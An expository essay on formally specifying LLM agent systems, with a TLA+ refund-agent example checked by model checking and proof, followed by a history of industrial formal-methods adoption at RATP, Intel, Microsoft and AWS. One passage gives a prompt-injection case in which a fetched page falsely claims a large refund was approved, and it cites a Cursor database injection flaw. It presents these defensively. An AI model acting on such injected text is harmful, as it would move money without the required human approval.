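# Formal specification of AI agent systems and the lessons of its industrial history

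## Formal specification and the parts of an agent system

Formal specification means stating what a computer system may do and what it must do in a language with precise mathematical meaning. This precision lets a machine check a design or a program against the specification. When requirements are written in English, people have to do that checking, and two readers may interpret the same sentence differently. A program can be correct only with respect to some specification, and no proof can establish that the specification describes what people wanted.

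Agent systems are fairly new to these methods and rather awkward to specify. An agent system consists of a language model and the software, tools, permissions and other agents through which it acts. Such systems now write code, answer customers and move money, and some of their actions are irreversible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on stating, checking and enforcing rules for these agents.

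### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns input text into output text. It cannot run a test, search an issue tracker or retrieve an earlier session. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that these abilities come from the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model, passes it information and carries out the actions its output specifies.

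The model and harness work in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request, with a name and arguments, to run an outside program. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the program, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, possibly after hundreds of tool calls.

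Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Everything that touches the outside world passes through other software first, where a team can put a check. But for some tools, including web search and web fetching, Anthropic's own servers run the loop. The application is usually not notified of a call to these tools until it has finished, so a check in the application's code comes too late.

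Researchers do not yet agree on what belongs to a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the text the model sees, and control mechanisms such as limits. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the same layer into eight components. This finer division helps people who write rules because it separates sandboxing from permissions, which product descriptions tend to group together as "security". Sandboxing sets the technical boundary, such as which files and network addresses the agent can reach, but even a perfectly isolated agent can delete the wrong file in its own folder. Permissions determine what the agent may do inside that boundary: which actions it may take automatically, which need a person's approval and which it may not take at all.

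An instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than 500 dollars without approval", is neither of these controls. It may influence the model but guarantees nothing, so Gertler and colleagues place mandatory checks outside the model's discretion. They also report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness (the software surrounding the model) and 12% in another on the 50 tasks of SWE-Bench Mobile, a coding benchmark. Claims about how an agent behaves therefore apply to the model and harness together.

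### Tools and other agents

A tool protocol is a standard for how agents find and call tools or other agents, so developers don't have to write new connecting code for every pairing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common choice for tools. Its main programming libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application that contains the language model, and it runs a client for each server it uses.

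Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two main messages. The client sends `tools/list` to get the server's tools, each listed with a name, a description and an input schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool accepts. It sends `tools/call` with the name of one tool and the arguments for it. Servers must validate all inputs, but the document only recommends ("SHOULD") having a human who can deny calls. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns security policies and consent to the host, so the team that builds the system has to supply a rule about large refunds.

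Agent2Agent (A2A) does the corresponding job between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, hands over a task and follows it through a fixed set of states such as working, input required and completed. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the agent doing the task is opaque to the caller, which sees the card and the task's states but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a customer-service agent that passes a difficult billing inquiry to a specialised billing agent, which may call its own tools over MCP.

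### Specification, verification and enforcement

Dantas and colleagues write an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), and a requirement on it as a formula φ. The expression π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies the requirement.

Specification means turning a requirement such as "large refunds need approval" into a formula φ. Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive search, that a model or program satisfies φ, preferably before deployment. (Dantas and colleagues use "verification" more loosely, to include checks on a single plan during or after its execution.) Enforcement means blocking or changing an action while the system runs because the action would break φ. A team can do one of these well and another badly. If the formula contains the wrong threshold, even flawless verification and strict enforcement will only ensure that the system follows the wrong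 threshold.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A finite run can refute it, because sending 800 dollars without approval violates the requirement no matter what happens later. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that an approved refund reaches the customer. No finite run can refute this, since the payment could still arrive later. Most teams will want some of each, because an agent could satisfy every safety property by refusing every request. The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

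### The refund agent

A hypothetical customer-service agent has four tools. `verify_identity` checks who the customer is, `issue_refund` pays money back, `send_email` writes to the customer and `fetch_page` retrieves a web page. The company's one firm rule is that a human must approve any refund above 500 dollars before it goes out.

TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes a system through its variables and the ways in which a step may change them. Four variables are enough for one conversation. `verified` is true once the identity check has succeeded, while `requested`, `approved` and `paid` are sets of refunds, each with an order number and an amount. A first design could look like this:

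```
Init        ≜  verified = FALSE ∧ requested = {} ∧ approved = {} ∧ paid = {}

Verify      ≜  verified′ = TRUE
Request(r)  ≜  requested′ = requested ∪ {r}
Approve(r)  ≜  r ∈ requested ∧ approved′ = approved ∪ {r}
Pay(r)      ≜  verified ∧ r ∈ requested ∧ paid′ = paid ∪ {r}

Next        ≜  Verify ∨ (∃ r ∈ Refunds : Request(r) ∨ Approve(r) ∨ Pay(r))

Spec        ≜  Init ∧ □[Next]_v
```

A prime marks a variable's value in the next state. Variables that an action does not mention keep their values, though in a real TLA+ file the author has to write that out. `Request(r)` means that the language model emits an `issue_refund` call, `Approve(r)` that a staff member presses a button the agent has no tool to press, and `Pay(r)` that the harness carries out the call. `Next`, the next-step relation, lists everything that may happen.

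The last line has the standard form of a TLA+ specification. *TLA in Pictures* (2016) explains that it means `Init` is true of the first state and every step either is a `Next` step or leaves `v` unchanged. Here `v` is the list of the four variables, and allowing steps that leave them unchanged is convenient because emails and page fetches change none of them. The box □ means "always". It is almost the only unfamiliar logic involved; the specification of an invoice system in *Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006) contains no other temporal operator. Liveness requirements need another part, usually written L. Without L, the formula also allows runs that stop at any point, as a reply in the discussion thread *Hourly clock spec* notes for a clock.

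The company's rule becomes an invariant:

```
Rule  ≜  ∀ r ∈ paid : r.amount > 500 ⇒ r ∈ approved
```

In words: every refund in `paid` with an amount above 500 is also in `approved`. The claim to check is Spec ⇒ □Rule, meaning that the rule holds in every state of every run the design allows. It is false. Let r be a refund of 800 dollars on order 1182:

| State | Step leading to it | verified | requested | approved | paid |
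|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | FALSE | {} | {} | {} |
| 1 | Verify | TRUE | {} | {} | {} |
| 2 | Request(r) | TRUE | {r} | {} | {} |
| 3 | Pay(r) | TRUE | {r} | {} | {r} |

Whoever wrote this design thought of the customer's identity and forgot the amount. The repair is a guard, one more condition that must be true before the payment can happen:

```
Pay(r)  ≜  verified ∧ r ∈ requested
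           ∧ (r.amount ≤ 500 ∨ r ∈ approved)
           ∧ paid′ = paid ∪ {r}
```

### How a machine checks the rule

Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of such a description for one that breaks a property. (The "model" here is the mathematical description, not the language model.) Suppose only two refunds are possible, one of 400 dollars and one of 800. The first design then has 34 reachable states, and in five of them the larger refund has gone out without approval. If a model checker searches short runs first, it stops at one of these five states and prints the run that leads there, which is called a counterexample. Here the counterexample would be the run in the table or the same run with its first two steps swapped. With the guard in place, 29 states are reachable and none breaks the rule. The search needs a finite and in practice manageable number of states, so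 this check covers only the two refunds and not every possible refund.

Theorem proving does not have that restriction. A person or a program writes a proof, and a proof checker checks every inference. For the guarded design, the proof is a short induction. The rule holds at the start because `paid` is empty. `Verify` and `Request` change neither `paid` nor `approved`. `Approve` only adds to `approved`, which cannot break the rule, and `Pay` adds a refund to `paid` only if it is small or has approval. So if the rule holds before a step, it also holds afterward, regardless of the number of refunds or their amounts.

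An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values make a formula over numbers, strings and similar data true. It suits questions about a single decision. A team can ask it for an amount and an approval status that pass the guard and yet break the rule:

(amount ≤ 500 ∨ approved) ∧ amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved

The solver finds no counterexamples. If a programmer had mistakenly typed 5000 into the guard, the solver would have returned one, such as 501 dollars without approval.

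### Random text, structured calls

None of these checks needs the language model to be predictable, and it is not. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Bolin describes how the harness obtains them by sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software draws one. The same complaint from the same customer can thus lead to a refund call on Monday and a polite refusal on Tuesday. The call itself, however, is plain data:

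```
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order": "1182", "amount": 800}}
```

The harness can read the amount, compare it with 500 and look for the refund in `approved`. The result is yes or no, and it does not depend on why the model emitted the call. The specification handles the model's randomness similarly. It allows `Request(r)` at any moment and for any refund, without assigning probabilities, so a rule that holds in every run of `Spec` holds whatever the model samples, provided that the real harness works as `Spec` describes. This is also a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice that developers who are extracting a decision from the model's free text should make it a tool call instead.

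A demonstration by the Agentic AI Foundation applies such a test to money transfers. Software validates the arguments of a call against the tool's published schema before the ledger runs, and the agent can try to repair a call that fails. A schema covers only the arguments. It can require that the amount be a number, or cap it, but it can't check whether a human has approved the refund. Approval is part of the system's state, so the harness has to track it.

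The separation between text and state matters most when somebody tampers with the text. Prompt injection is text in outside content, such as a web page, that the model takes as an instruction. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported vulnerability in a database connection for the code editor Cursor, where the software did not separate user-written text from trusted commands, so the text could act on the database with the agent's permissions. In the refund system, `fetch_page` might return a page containing the sentence "approval for 800 dollars already given", and the model might well emit the refund call. The harness would not pay, because it would find nothing in `approved`.

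`send_email` is harder to govern because the body of an email is one long string. A logical formula can test the recipient's address far more easily than it can test whether the text promises the customer 800 dollars, and an agent that sends such a promise has not broken the invariant.

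## Why formal specification took decades to reach industry

The induction that settled the refund rule is an old technique. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to attach logical statements, called assertions, to points in a program. An entry assertion states what must be true when the program starts, and an exit assertion states what will be true if it finishes. The proof follows each path from one assertion to the next and shows that if the first holds, the second will too. Programmers could then prove a program correct for every permitted input, which a handful of tests cannot do.

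*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 130 specialists whether formal methods (formal specification, verification and the tools for both) were ready for extensive use in industry. 27% answered yes, and 68% answered "only to a limited extent".

Some of the delay was technical. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, recalled in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979) that the original method covered only programs built from assignments, jumps and halts. Researchers needed years to extend it to a language as rich as Cobol, which was widely used in business. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues attribute automatic checking of state machines to later work by Pnueli, Lamport, Clarke, Emerson and others.

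VDM, Z and B, specification methods that experts associate with the 1980s, let engineers describe a system's state mathematically and refine the description step by step towards code. One expert in the 2020 survey complained that standards in some industries still mention these methods and that this delays the introduction of newer ones.

### The 1979 argument against program verification

The best-known attack on verification appeared while the field was still young. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from mathematics, arguing that a published proof is not enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. It quotes an estimate of 200,000 new theorems a year, most of which everyone ignores. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In the paper's account, belief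 grows as other mathematicians read a proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere, and they are also the ones who find the errors.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that nobody will read and check a proof about a program the way mathematicians check each other's proofs, because proofs about programs are long, shallow and dull. In the paper's scenario, a 300-line input/output package produces 20,000 lines of verification. The paper concluded that without readers, people cannot gradually come to trust such a proof.

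In their view, an automatic verifier would not help, because programmers would have to take its verdict on faith. A programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" still does not know within what limits the program works or what happens outside them. Confidence in the proof may even do harm by encouraging designers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling exceptions because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

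Their next objection concerns the specification. What people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to use informal judgement to get from one to the other. The specifications of real systems are also often about as large as the systems themselves, and they change daily or even hourly. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

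Finally, they denied that many small proofs would combine into a large one. Production software contains patches, user interfaces and error messages as well as tidy algorithms, and changing a single line can wreck it. They saw no reason to believe that a proof would survive such a change. They noted that nobody had yet verified a Cobol system that prints real checks.

### The replies

Leslie Lamport, later the author of TLA+, answered that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a general election cannot decide which. He compared programmers who rely on a few test cases to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on some diagrams.

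Maurer's letter answered the argument point by point. He wrote that programmers trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and could come to trust verifiers in the same way. He also pointed out that a program with *n* subroutines needs *n* + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program. Unmodified subroutines keep their entry and exit assertions, so most of the old proof survives a careful modification. He conceded that one can prove program correctness (the program meets its specification) but not specification correctness (the specification is what the users wanted).

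He also disputed that nobody gets excited about a verification. A colleague could not explain why a short sorting program always stops. The program walks along 100 numbers with an index I. If two neighbours are in order, it moves one place forward. If they are not, it swaps them and moves one place back, except at the start of the list, where it moves forward. Since I wanders up and down, it does not measure progress. Maurer was a mile down the highway when he thought of counting U, the number of all pairs in the wrong order, and he drove back to tell his colleague. The expression that works is 2U − I + 99:

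| What happens in one pass | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, move forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap at the start, move forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap elsewhere, move back | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The program must stop because the expression is a whole number, is never negative at the top of the loop, and decreases on every pass. De Millo and his co-authors replied that this example supported their own argument. They said Maurer could study eleven lines of code closely because they were compact and interesting, but would hardly do the same for the report-writing code deep inside an accounting package. They added that no objective evidence showed verification to be even as effective as ad hoc testing.

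In a later note on *Letter to the Editor* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), Lamport said the paper made excellent observations, but he objected that it contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with verification's most naive advocates. He conceded that there were, unfortunately, quite a few such advocates.

Results over the next thirty years refuted part of the argument. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, list machine-checked proofs of the four-colour theorem, of an optimising C compiler and of parts of operating systems. They argue that a proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why, and that a computer can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. They also observe that programs are long formal texts and mostly work, so people must have ways of managing such texts.

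The claim that a proof is worthless unless people read it has therefore not held up. The objection that people must translate their wishes into formulas informally still holds, because no later result removes that step. The objection about change is weaker but still has some force, as the surveys below suggest. The complaint about evidence also holds up surprisingly well. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, still describe the evidence that formal methods are useful as scarce and largely anecdotal.

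The 1979 paper criticizes proofs about finished programs. Most of its objections to their length and dullness do not apply to a short description of a design, such as the refund system's four variables. Colleagues can read and argue about such a description, and a model checker can search its possible states without anyone writing a proof.

### What a full proof costs

Maurer offered in 1979 to prove a two-page check-writing program correct for about 10,000 dollars, and admitted that this was not cost-effective. The best-known later figures come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers reported in 2009 that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and that the proof tying this code to its specification had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing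 and writing the kernel had taken a little over 2 person-years.

At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, one person proves roughly 800 lines of code correct a year. A company might pay for that work on a kernel that everything else depends on, but is unlikely to for a web shop that its programmers rewrite every few months. Formalizing mathematics took similar effort at the time. Asperti and colleagues cite estimates of a week to turn one textbook page into machine-checkable form, and 140 person-years for the standard bachelor's curriculum. All these figures predate AI systems that write proofs.

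Writing a design specification takes far less work than proving code correct. In *Using Formal Methods at Work*, Wayne describes spending days trying to find out why a kill switch failed to stop a system's jobs. While writing a specification, he immediately saw that the switch prevented new jobs from joining the queue but did not stop the processing of jobs already in it. Wayne discloses that he sells training in these methods. His account shows that a specification can be worth the effort without any proof, but not how often it is.

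### The adoption surveys

Advocates knew early on that exaggeration was hurting them. Anthony Hall's "Seven Myths of Formal Methods" (1990) rejected the beliefs that formal methods guarantee perfect software and that only highly critical systems benefit from them. Two years later, Barroca and McDermid called the methods "both oversold and under-used".

Researchers then began to collect experience more systematically. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) surveyed industrial applications in several countries through case studies and favoured the methods. Knight and colleagues (1997) used a field experiment to investigate why formal methods were not used more widely, and raised the difficulty of maintaining specifications and proofs as one problem. Woodcock and colleagues (2009) gathered questionnaire data on 62 industrial projects and found that overheads fall when a team uses a method repeatedly.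 All three studied mainly people who had tried formal methods, so they provide more evidence about what happens after adoption than about why most companies never started.

In June 2020, Garavel and colleagues invited 170 prominent experts, whom they chose themselves, and 130 of them (76%) answered 30 questions. Of these respondents, 64% called the impact of formal methods on industrial software development a partial success, 29% a partial failure and 3% a success. Most thought the methods pay off, but only 15% expected an immediate return, while 59% expected one in the medium and long term.

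Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed a broader group. Between August 2017 and March 2019 they advertised a questionnaire on mailing lists, LinkedIn groups and similar channels, and received 216 responses. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants. Respondents expected scalability (coping with large and mixed systems) to be the most difficult obstacle in their future work, followed by skills and education. Maintaining proofs came last, which is evidence against the strong form of the 1979 objection about change. However, users of theorem provers rated proof maintenance as tough more often than users of model checkers did.

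These samples cannot show how common formal methods are. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that 1 to 2% of the people they reached responded, and that their sample covers at most 0.1% of the world's engineers of critical software. Only 36 of the 216 respondents had never applied formal methods. People who tried a method, disliked it and moved on have little reason to answer such a survey, and managers who never considered formal methods probably did not see it.

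Respondents with more experience of a method were more likely to plan further use of it, but the same selection bias makes this more hopeful result hard to interpret. It may mean that experience wins people over, or simply that the unconvinced had left. Respondents also may not have carried out their plans. A panel of eminent specialists has a different bias, since people who have devoted their careers to a method may find it easier to blame engineers' training than the method.

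In an older survey, Austin and Parkin sent out 444 questionnaires around 1992 and got 111 back, mostly from users of Z and VDM in Britain. Gleirscher and Marmsoler obtained a copy only after finishing their own study and found the conclusions nearly identical. People still had trouble with the notation and its mathematics and still resisted changing the way they work, while tools and the expressiveness of the languages had improved more. Scalability, the top obstacle in the later survey, does not appear in the earlier one, perhaps because few users in 1992 had got far enough to run into it.

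### Which causes the evidence supports

Garavel and colleagues gave their experts a list of possible barriers and let each choose up to twelve. They did not sort the barriers by remedy, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Barrier | Experts who chose it | Where a remedy would have to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% | Universities and employers |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% | Better tools, and someone to pay for them |
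| Poor fit with the industrial design life cycle | 66.9% | Tools and organisations |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8% | Tools and teaching |
| Developers reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% | Organisations |
| Managers unaware of formal methods | 57.7% | Organisations |
| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% | Organisations, customers and regulators |
| Poor fit with standard certification | 46.9% | Regulators and standards bodies |
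| Too costly, with no immediate added value | 26.9% | Mostly tools |
| Too slow for time-to-market constraints | 17.7% | Tools and organisations |
| Industrial practices change too often | 8.5% | Organisations |

Only about a quarter of the experts chose cost as an obstacle, which seems odd given the seL4 figures. One possible explanation is that few companies get far enough to ask for a price. Another is that much of what experts now count as formal methods, such as automatic code analysis, requires no hand-written proof. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's results, cost appears as a problem of scalability, which practitioners rated as tough more often than people without practical experience did. Proof effort is probably a good explanation for why companies don't verify whole systems, but a weaker one for why so few write even a two-page specification of a design.

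**A shortage of skills** is the cause with the broadest support. It comes first on the experts' list, second among Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents, and in the top three barriers, with tools and the industrial environment, in a 2013 study of 31 people from nine aerospace organisations. Wayne also considers education the biggest barrier, and ter Beek and colleagues want formal methods in every undergraduate computer science curriculum. Most of these people teach the subject or sell courses in it, so their opinion should count for somewhat less. But engineers in the surveys report the same difficulty, and it persisted from 1992 to 2019 while tools improved.

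Poor tools were one reason industry was slow to adopt formal specification. Respondents who planned to use formal methods less, the closest the surveys come to people who gave up, rated tool deficiencies as their top obstacle. The causes lie partly in universities. Two-thirds of the experts agreed that academic researchers put too little effort into usable and robust software, and many explained that careers depend on novel publications and that funders rarely pay for maintenance. A tool that nobody is responsible for maintaining is a risk for a company, even if its algorithms are good. The experts were split on the remedy, with 36% wanting industry to build professional tools and 39% wanting academia to do it.

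The experts' list had no entry for requirements that nobody had agreed on, so we cannot tell from their answers how much this problem matters. Older evidence suggests it matters a good deal. In the 1979 correspondence, Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations. They spent 48% of their annual staff hours on maintaining and enhancing existing systems. Of that time, 40% went into enhancements users had asked for and only 17% into emergency fixes and routine debugging. Hill concluded that companies needed ways to avoid writing the wrong specification far more urgently than ways to prove that a program met its specification.

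Wayne likewise advises against specifying much while a team is still using a prototype to find out what people want. Writing a specification can still expose a disagreement early. For example, "At least one node must always be online" might mean that one particular machine never goes down, or that at every moment some machine is up, and an author using a formal language has to choose between them.

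Formal specification is harder to justify when software is needed quickly and errors are easy to spot and fix. Hill preferred a program with two bugs now to a perfect one next year. That preference is rational for software like Wayne's example of a small reporting job, which staff can correct and run again. Few experts in the 2020 survey chose time pressure as a cause, and fewer chose changing practices, but the companies that find quick repair good enough are the least likely to have sent anyone to an expert panel. The pattern of adoption fits this cause rather well. The experts saw virtually no gap between research and practice at hardware companies, whose products are much harder to repair after sale than a website.

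Companies have had weak incentives to adopt formal methods. ter Beek and colleagues cite an estimate that poor software quality cost the United States at least 2.41 trillion dollars in 2022, but that does not persuade a particular company if its customers bear most of the cost. One expert in the 2020 survey said that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". Regulators have added little pressure. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that regulators were only a minor reason for using formal methods, well behind private interest, and noted that the relevant standards did not require formal methods even at the highest safety levels.

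Better tools can reduce the work of writing a proof, make formal methods easier to learn and fit checks into the software that developers already use, but a company must still decide what it wants its system to do, make a manager responsible for failures and give engineers time to learn. Even with good tools, the first use of a formal method has a high overhead. Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite experience that later uses can have as little as a tenth of that overhead. A company that tries a formal method on a single project therefore sees it when the overhead is highest, and its managers may well decide on that basis whether to use it again.

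## What the successful industrial cases had in common

Some organisations kept using formal specification for years after an expensive first project. The best documented are the builders of a Paris metro line, Intel, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several European makers of complex machines. They specified very different things, and only some proved anything about the deployed code.

### Paris Métro line 14

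Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 without drivers, so nobody on board could brake if the control software failed to. This risk seems to have motivated the use of a formal method more than any past accident did. RATP, the Paris transport operator, promoted and supported the B method and its tool Atelier B, according to *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017).

Engineers at the supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the specification, which covered the safety-critical part of the train control software. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) cites internal handbooks on writing and validating B, which suggests that the company had an organised method rather than one enthusiast's experiment.

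Engineers refined the abstract B model step by step, and software translated the final version into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. At each step, Atelier B generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the model's operations to preserve its invariant and for the detailed model to do only what the abstract one allows. Software proves most of them, and people prove the rest.

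The models for line 14 contained more than 110,000 lines of B and yielded 86,000 lines of Ada. Nobody found a bug in that code after the proofs. Suppliers then used B for subway controllers around the world. For one of these controllers, 500,000 lines of B became 300,000 lines of Ada and produced 160,000 proof obligations. Proving them was still a substantial part of the development cost, even though most of the proving was automated.

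The proofs did not cover the non-critical software. Like any proof, they also did not establish whether the abstract model was right, for instance whether it assumed realistic braking distances.

### Intel after the Pentium bug

In May 1994 Intel's own testers noticed that its Pentium processor divided some numbers slightly wrong. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a lookup table that lacked 16 entries because of a mathematical mistake in its definition. Five of the missing entries caused wrong results, for about one in nine billion values. After a professor drew public attention to the problem, Intel took a $475 million charge.

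Intel had been funding academic research on the main techniques in formal methods since 1990, before the bug (O'Leary, 2016, *Chips with Confidence*). After the bug, it set up a verification research group in early 1995, and production use began in 1999.

Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, describe one of the most ambitious projects that followed. They specified the execution cluster, the part of the processor that does the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions. (A processor breaks each instruction of a program into these smaller steps.) For every microinstruction the specification has roughly this form:

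constraints on the inputs and the surrounding circuit ⇒ result written back = spec(operation, source data)

Five to eight verification engineers worked on the project at any time, for a total of about twenty person-years. They belonged to the product's validation team, while circuit designers wrote the circuit.

Their tool, Forte, relies on symbolic simulation, which puts a letter such as p or q on each input wire instead of a 0 or a 1, and computes a formula for every wire that depends on it. For a circuit that adds two bits, Forte computes one formula for the carry and one for the sum, then checks that the carry equals "p and q" and that the sum equals "exactly one of p and q". One run covers all four possible inputs. The advantage is much greater for an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers, which has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

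For this cluster, the team dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and generate random inputs until most of those situations have occurred. Three bugs still reached the first chips, the fewest of any cluster. The team was about as large as a typical testing team, or slightly larger. The comparison favors the team a little, because it could reuse code and experience from Intel's verification of arithmetic in earlier processors.

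The model left out memory and caches, and one of the three bugs came from the boundary between the modeled and unmodeled parts. The cluster correctly followed its protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself gave the wrong result.

Kaivola and colleagues also explain why formal verification so often looks like poor value. If a company adds it on top of full testing, testing finds most of the bugs and gets the credit. A small verification effort then finds nothing new, and a thorough one finds only a few bugs in obscure parts of the design. Mixing the two methods within one component saves little, because testers still have to exercise the verified parts to reach situations nobody thought of. Twenty person-years of verification looks expensive on top of full testing, but it is a fairly ordinary expense if it replaces that testing.

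### Microsoft's driver checker

A device driver is software that lets an operating system control a piece of hardware, such as a disk or a network card. Hardware companies write many of the drivers for Windows. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of the system crashes in Windows XP to driver bugs. Microsoft responded with Static Driver Verifier, a product built around a research tool called SLAM.

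Microsoft specified only how a driver may call Windows functions. One rule requires a driver to alternate strictly between acquiring and releasing a lock, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Verification experts wrote the first rules with advice from specialists on the driver functions. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* quotes a senior manager as saying, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The team wrote guidelines in 2007, and ordinary engineers and summer interns then took over much of the work. Experts had written only 60 of the more than 210 rules in version 2.0.

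SLAM first turns the driver into a simplified program that keeps the same branches, loops and calls but replaces the variables with true-or-false ones that record facts relevant to the rule. The simplified program can follow every path the driver can, and usually more, so if none of its paths breaks the rule, the driver obeys the rule. If a path breaks the rule, SLAM checks whether the real driver could follow that path.

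A driver might acquire a lock if x > 0 and later release it if x > 0. The first simplified program ignores x, so it has a path that skips the acquisition but still performs the release, which no value of x permits in the real driver. SLAM therefore changes the simplified program to track whether x > 0, which removes the bad path, and searches again.

This process could go on forever, but on large classes of drivers it reached a definite answer more than 96% of the time. For one of these classes, the second version of SLAM cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4%, which let Microsoft make the check compulsory for Windows 7 drivers. Developers only had to supply their existing build script. These figures show that the tool gave usable answers, but they don't measure how many crashes it prevented.

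The rules didn't cover most of what a driver is supposed to do, so a driver could handle its locks perfectly and still write the wrong data to a disk. The checker also replaced the rest of Windows with simplified, hand-written stand-ins.

Microsoft has retired the tool. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL, which searches code as if it were a database, as the replacement for driver certification, but says CodeQL cannot yet offer the same checks. Developers who replied expressed little regret. One wrote that running the old tool had become "very problematic", and another blamed years of neglect. The underlying method had not failed, but a checker needs maintenance as compilers and operating systems change.

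### TLA+ at Amazon Web Services

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that Amazon's use of formal specification began when Newcombe, an engineer, became dissatisfied with the quality of several distributed systems (systems that run on many machines at once), rather than after a single disaster. Some bugs in such systems permanently destroy customers' data. Newcombe had not considered formal methods until a researcher used one to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-known, award-winning design. His colleagues had almost no spare time for the idea until Rath needed more certainty about DynamoDB, a database launched in 2012, than tests and informal proofs had provided.

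The engineers who worked on the systems wrote the specifications themselves, after two to three weeks of learning. They specified designs, mainly the algorithms that keep copies of data consistent when machines or networks fail. They wrote in TLA+ or PlusCal, a companion language that looks more like a program, and checked the specifications with the TLC model checker. Newcombe presented the method to them as "Debugging Designs", and its advocates initially avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof".

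Newcombe and colleagues list six specifications of between 102 and 939 lines. Together these revealed ten bugs in the designs, and more in proposed fixes and optimisations. One bug in DynamoDB could lose data, but only after a sequence of at least 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive tests had missed it. In another case, a team had reviewed a fix for a known bug, but the model checker found that the bug could still occur by a different route.

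The specifications left out performance. A slow server can make its clients retry their requests, which slows it further until the service is unusable, even though every step in the design is correct. The engineers knew of no practical way to predict this with TLA+.

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that as Amazon introduced TLA+ beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with it because it resembles mathematics more than programming. Since 2019 Amazon has therefore developed P, a language in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 storage team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early. The 2015 figure of two to three weeks for learning TLA+ was probably too optimistic for most engineers, because it came from early adopters,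 some of whom taught themselves in the evenings and at weekends.

Amazon kept using TLA+, however. Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) counted dozens of projects over more than ten years. Slides from AWS (2024) quote one team that found TLA+ perhaps most useful as precise documentation of its protocols, ahead of finding bugs with the model checker.

### Dezyne in machine control

Dezyne is a commercial language and tool for software that controls machines. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners from companies that use it, including ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. Everyday frustration seems to have led to its adoption. One interviewee recalled that testing had been the only way to discover failures, which took a lot of time to reproduce.

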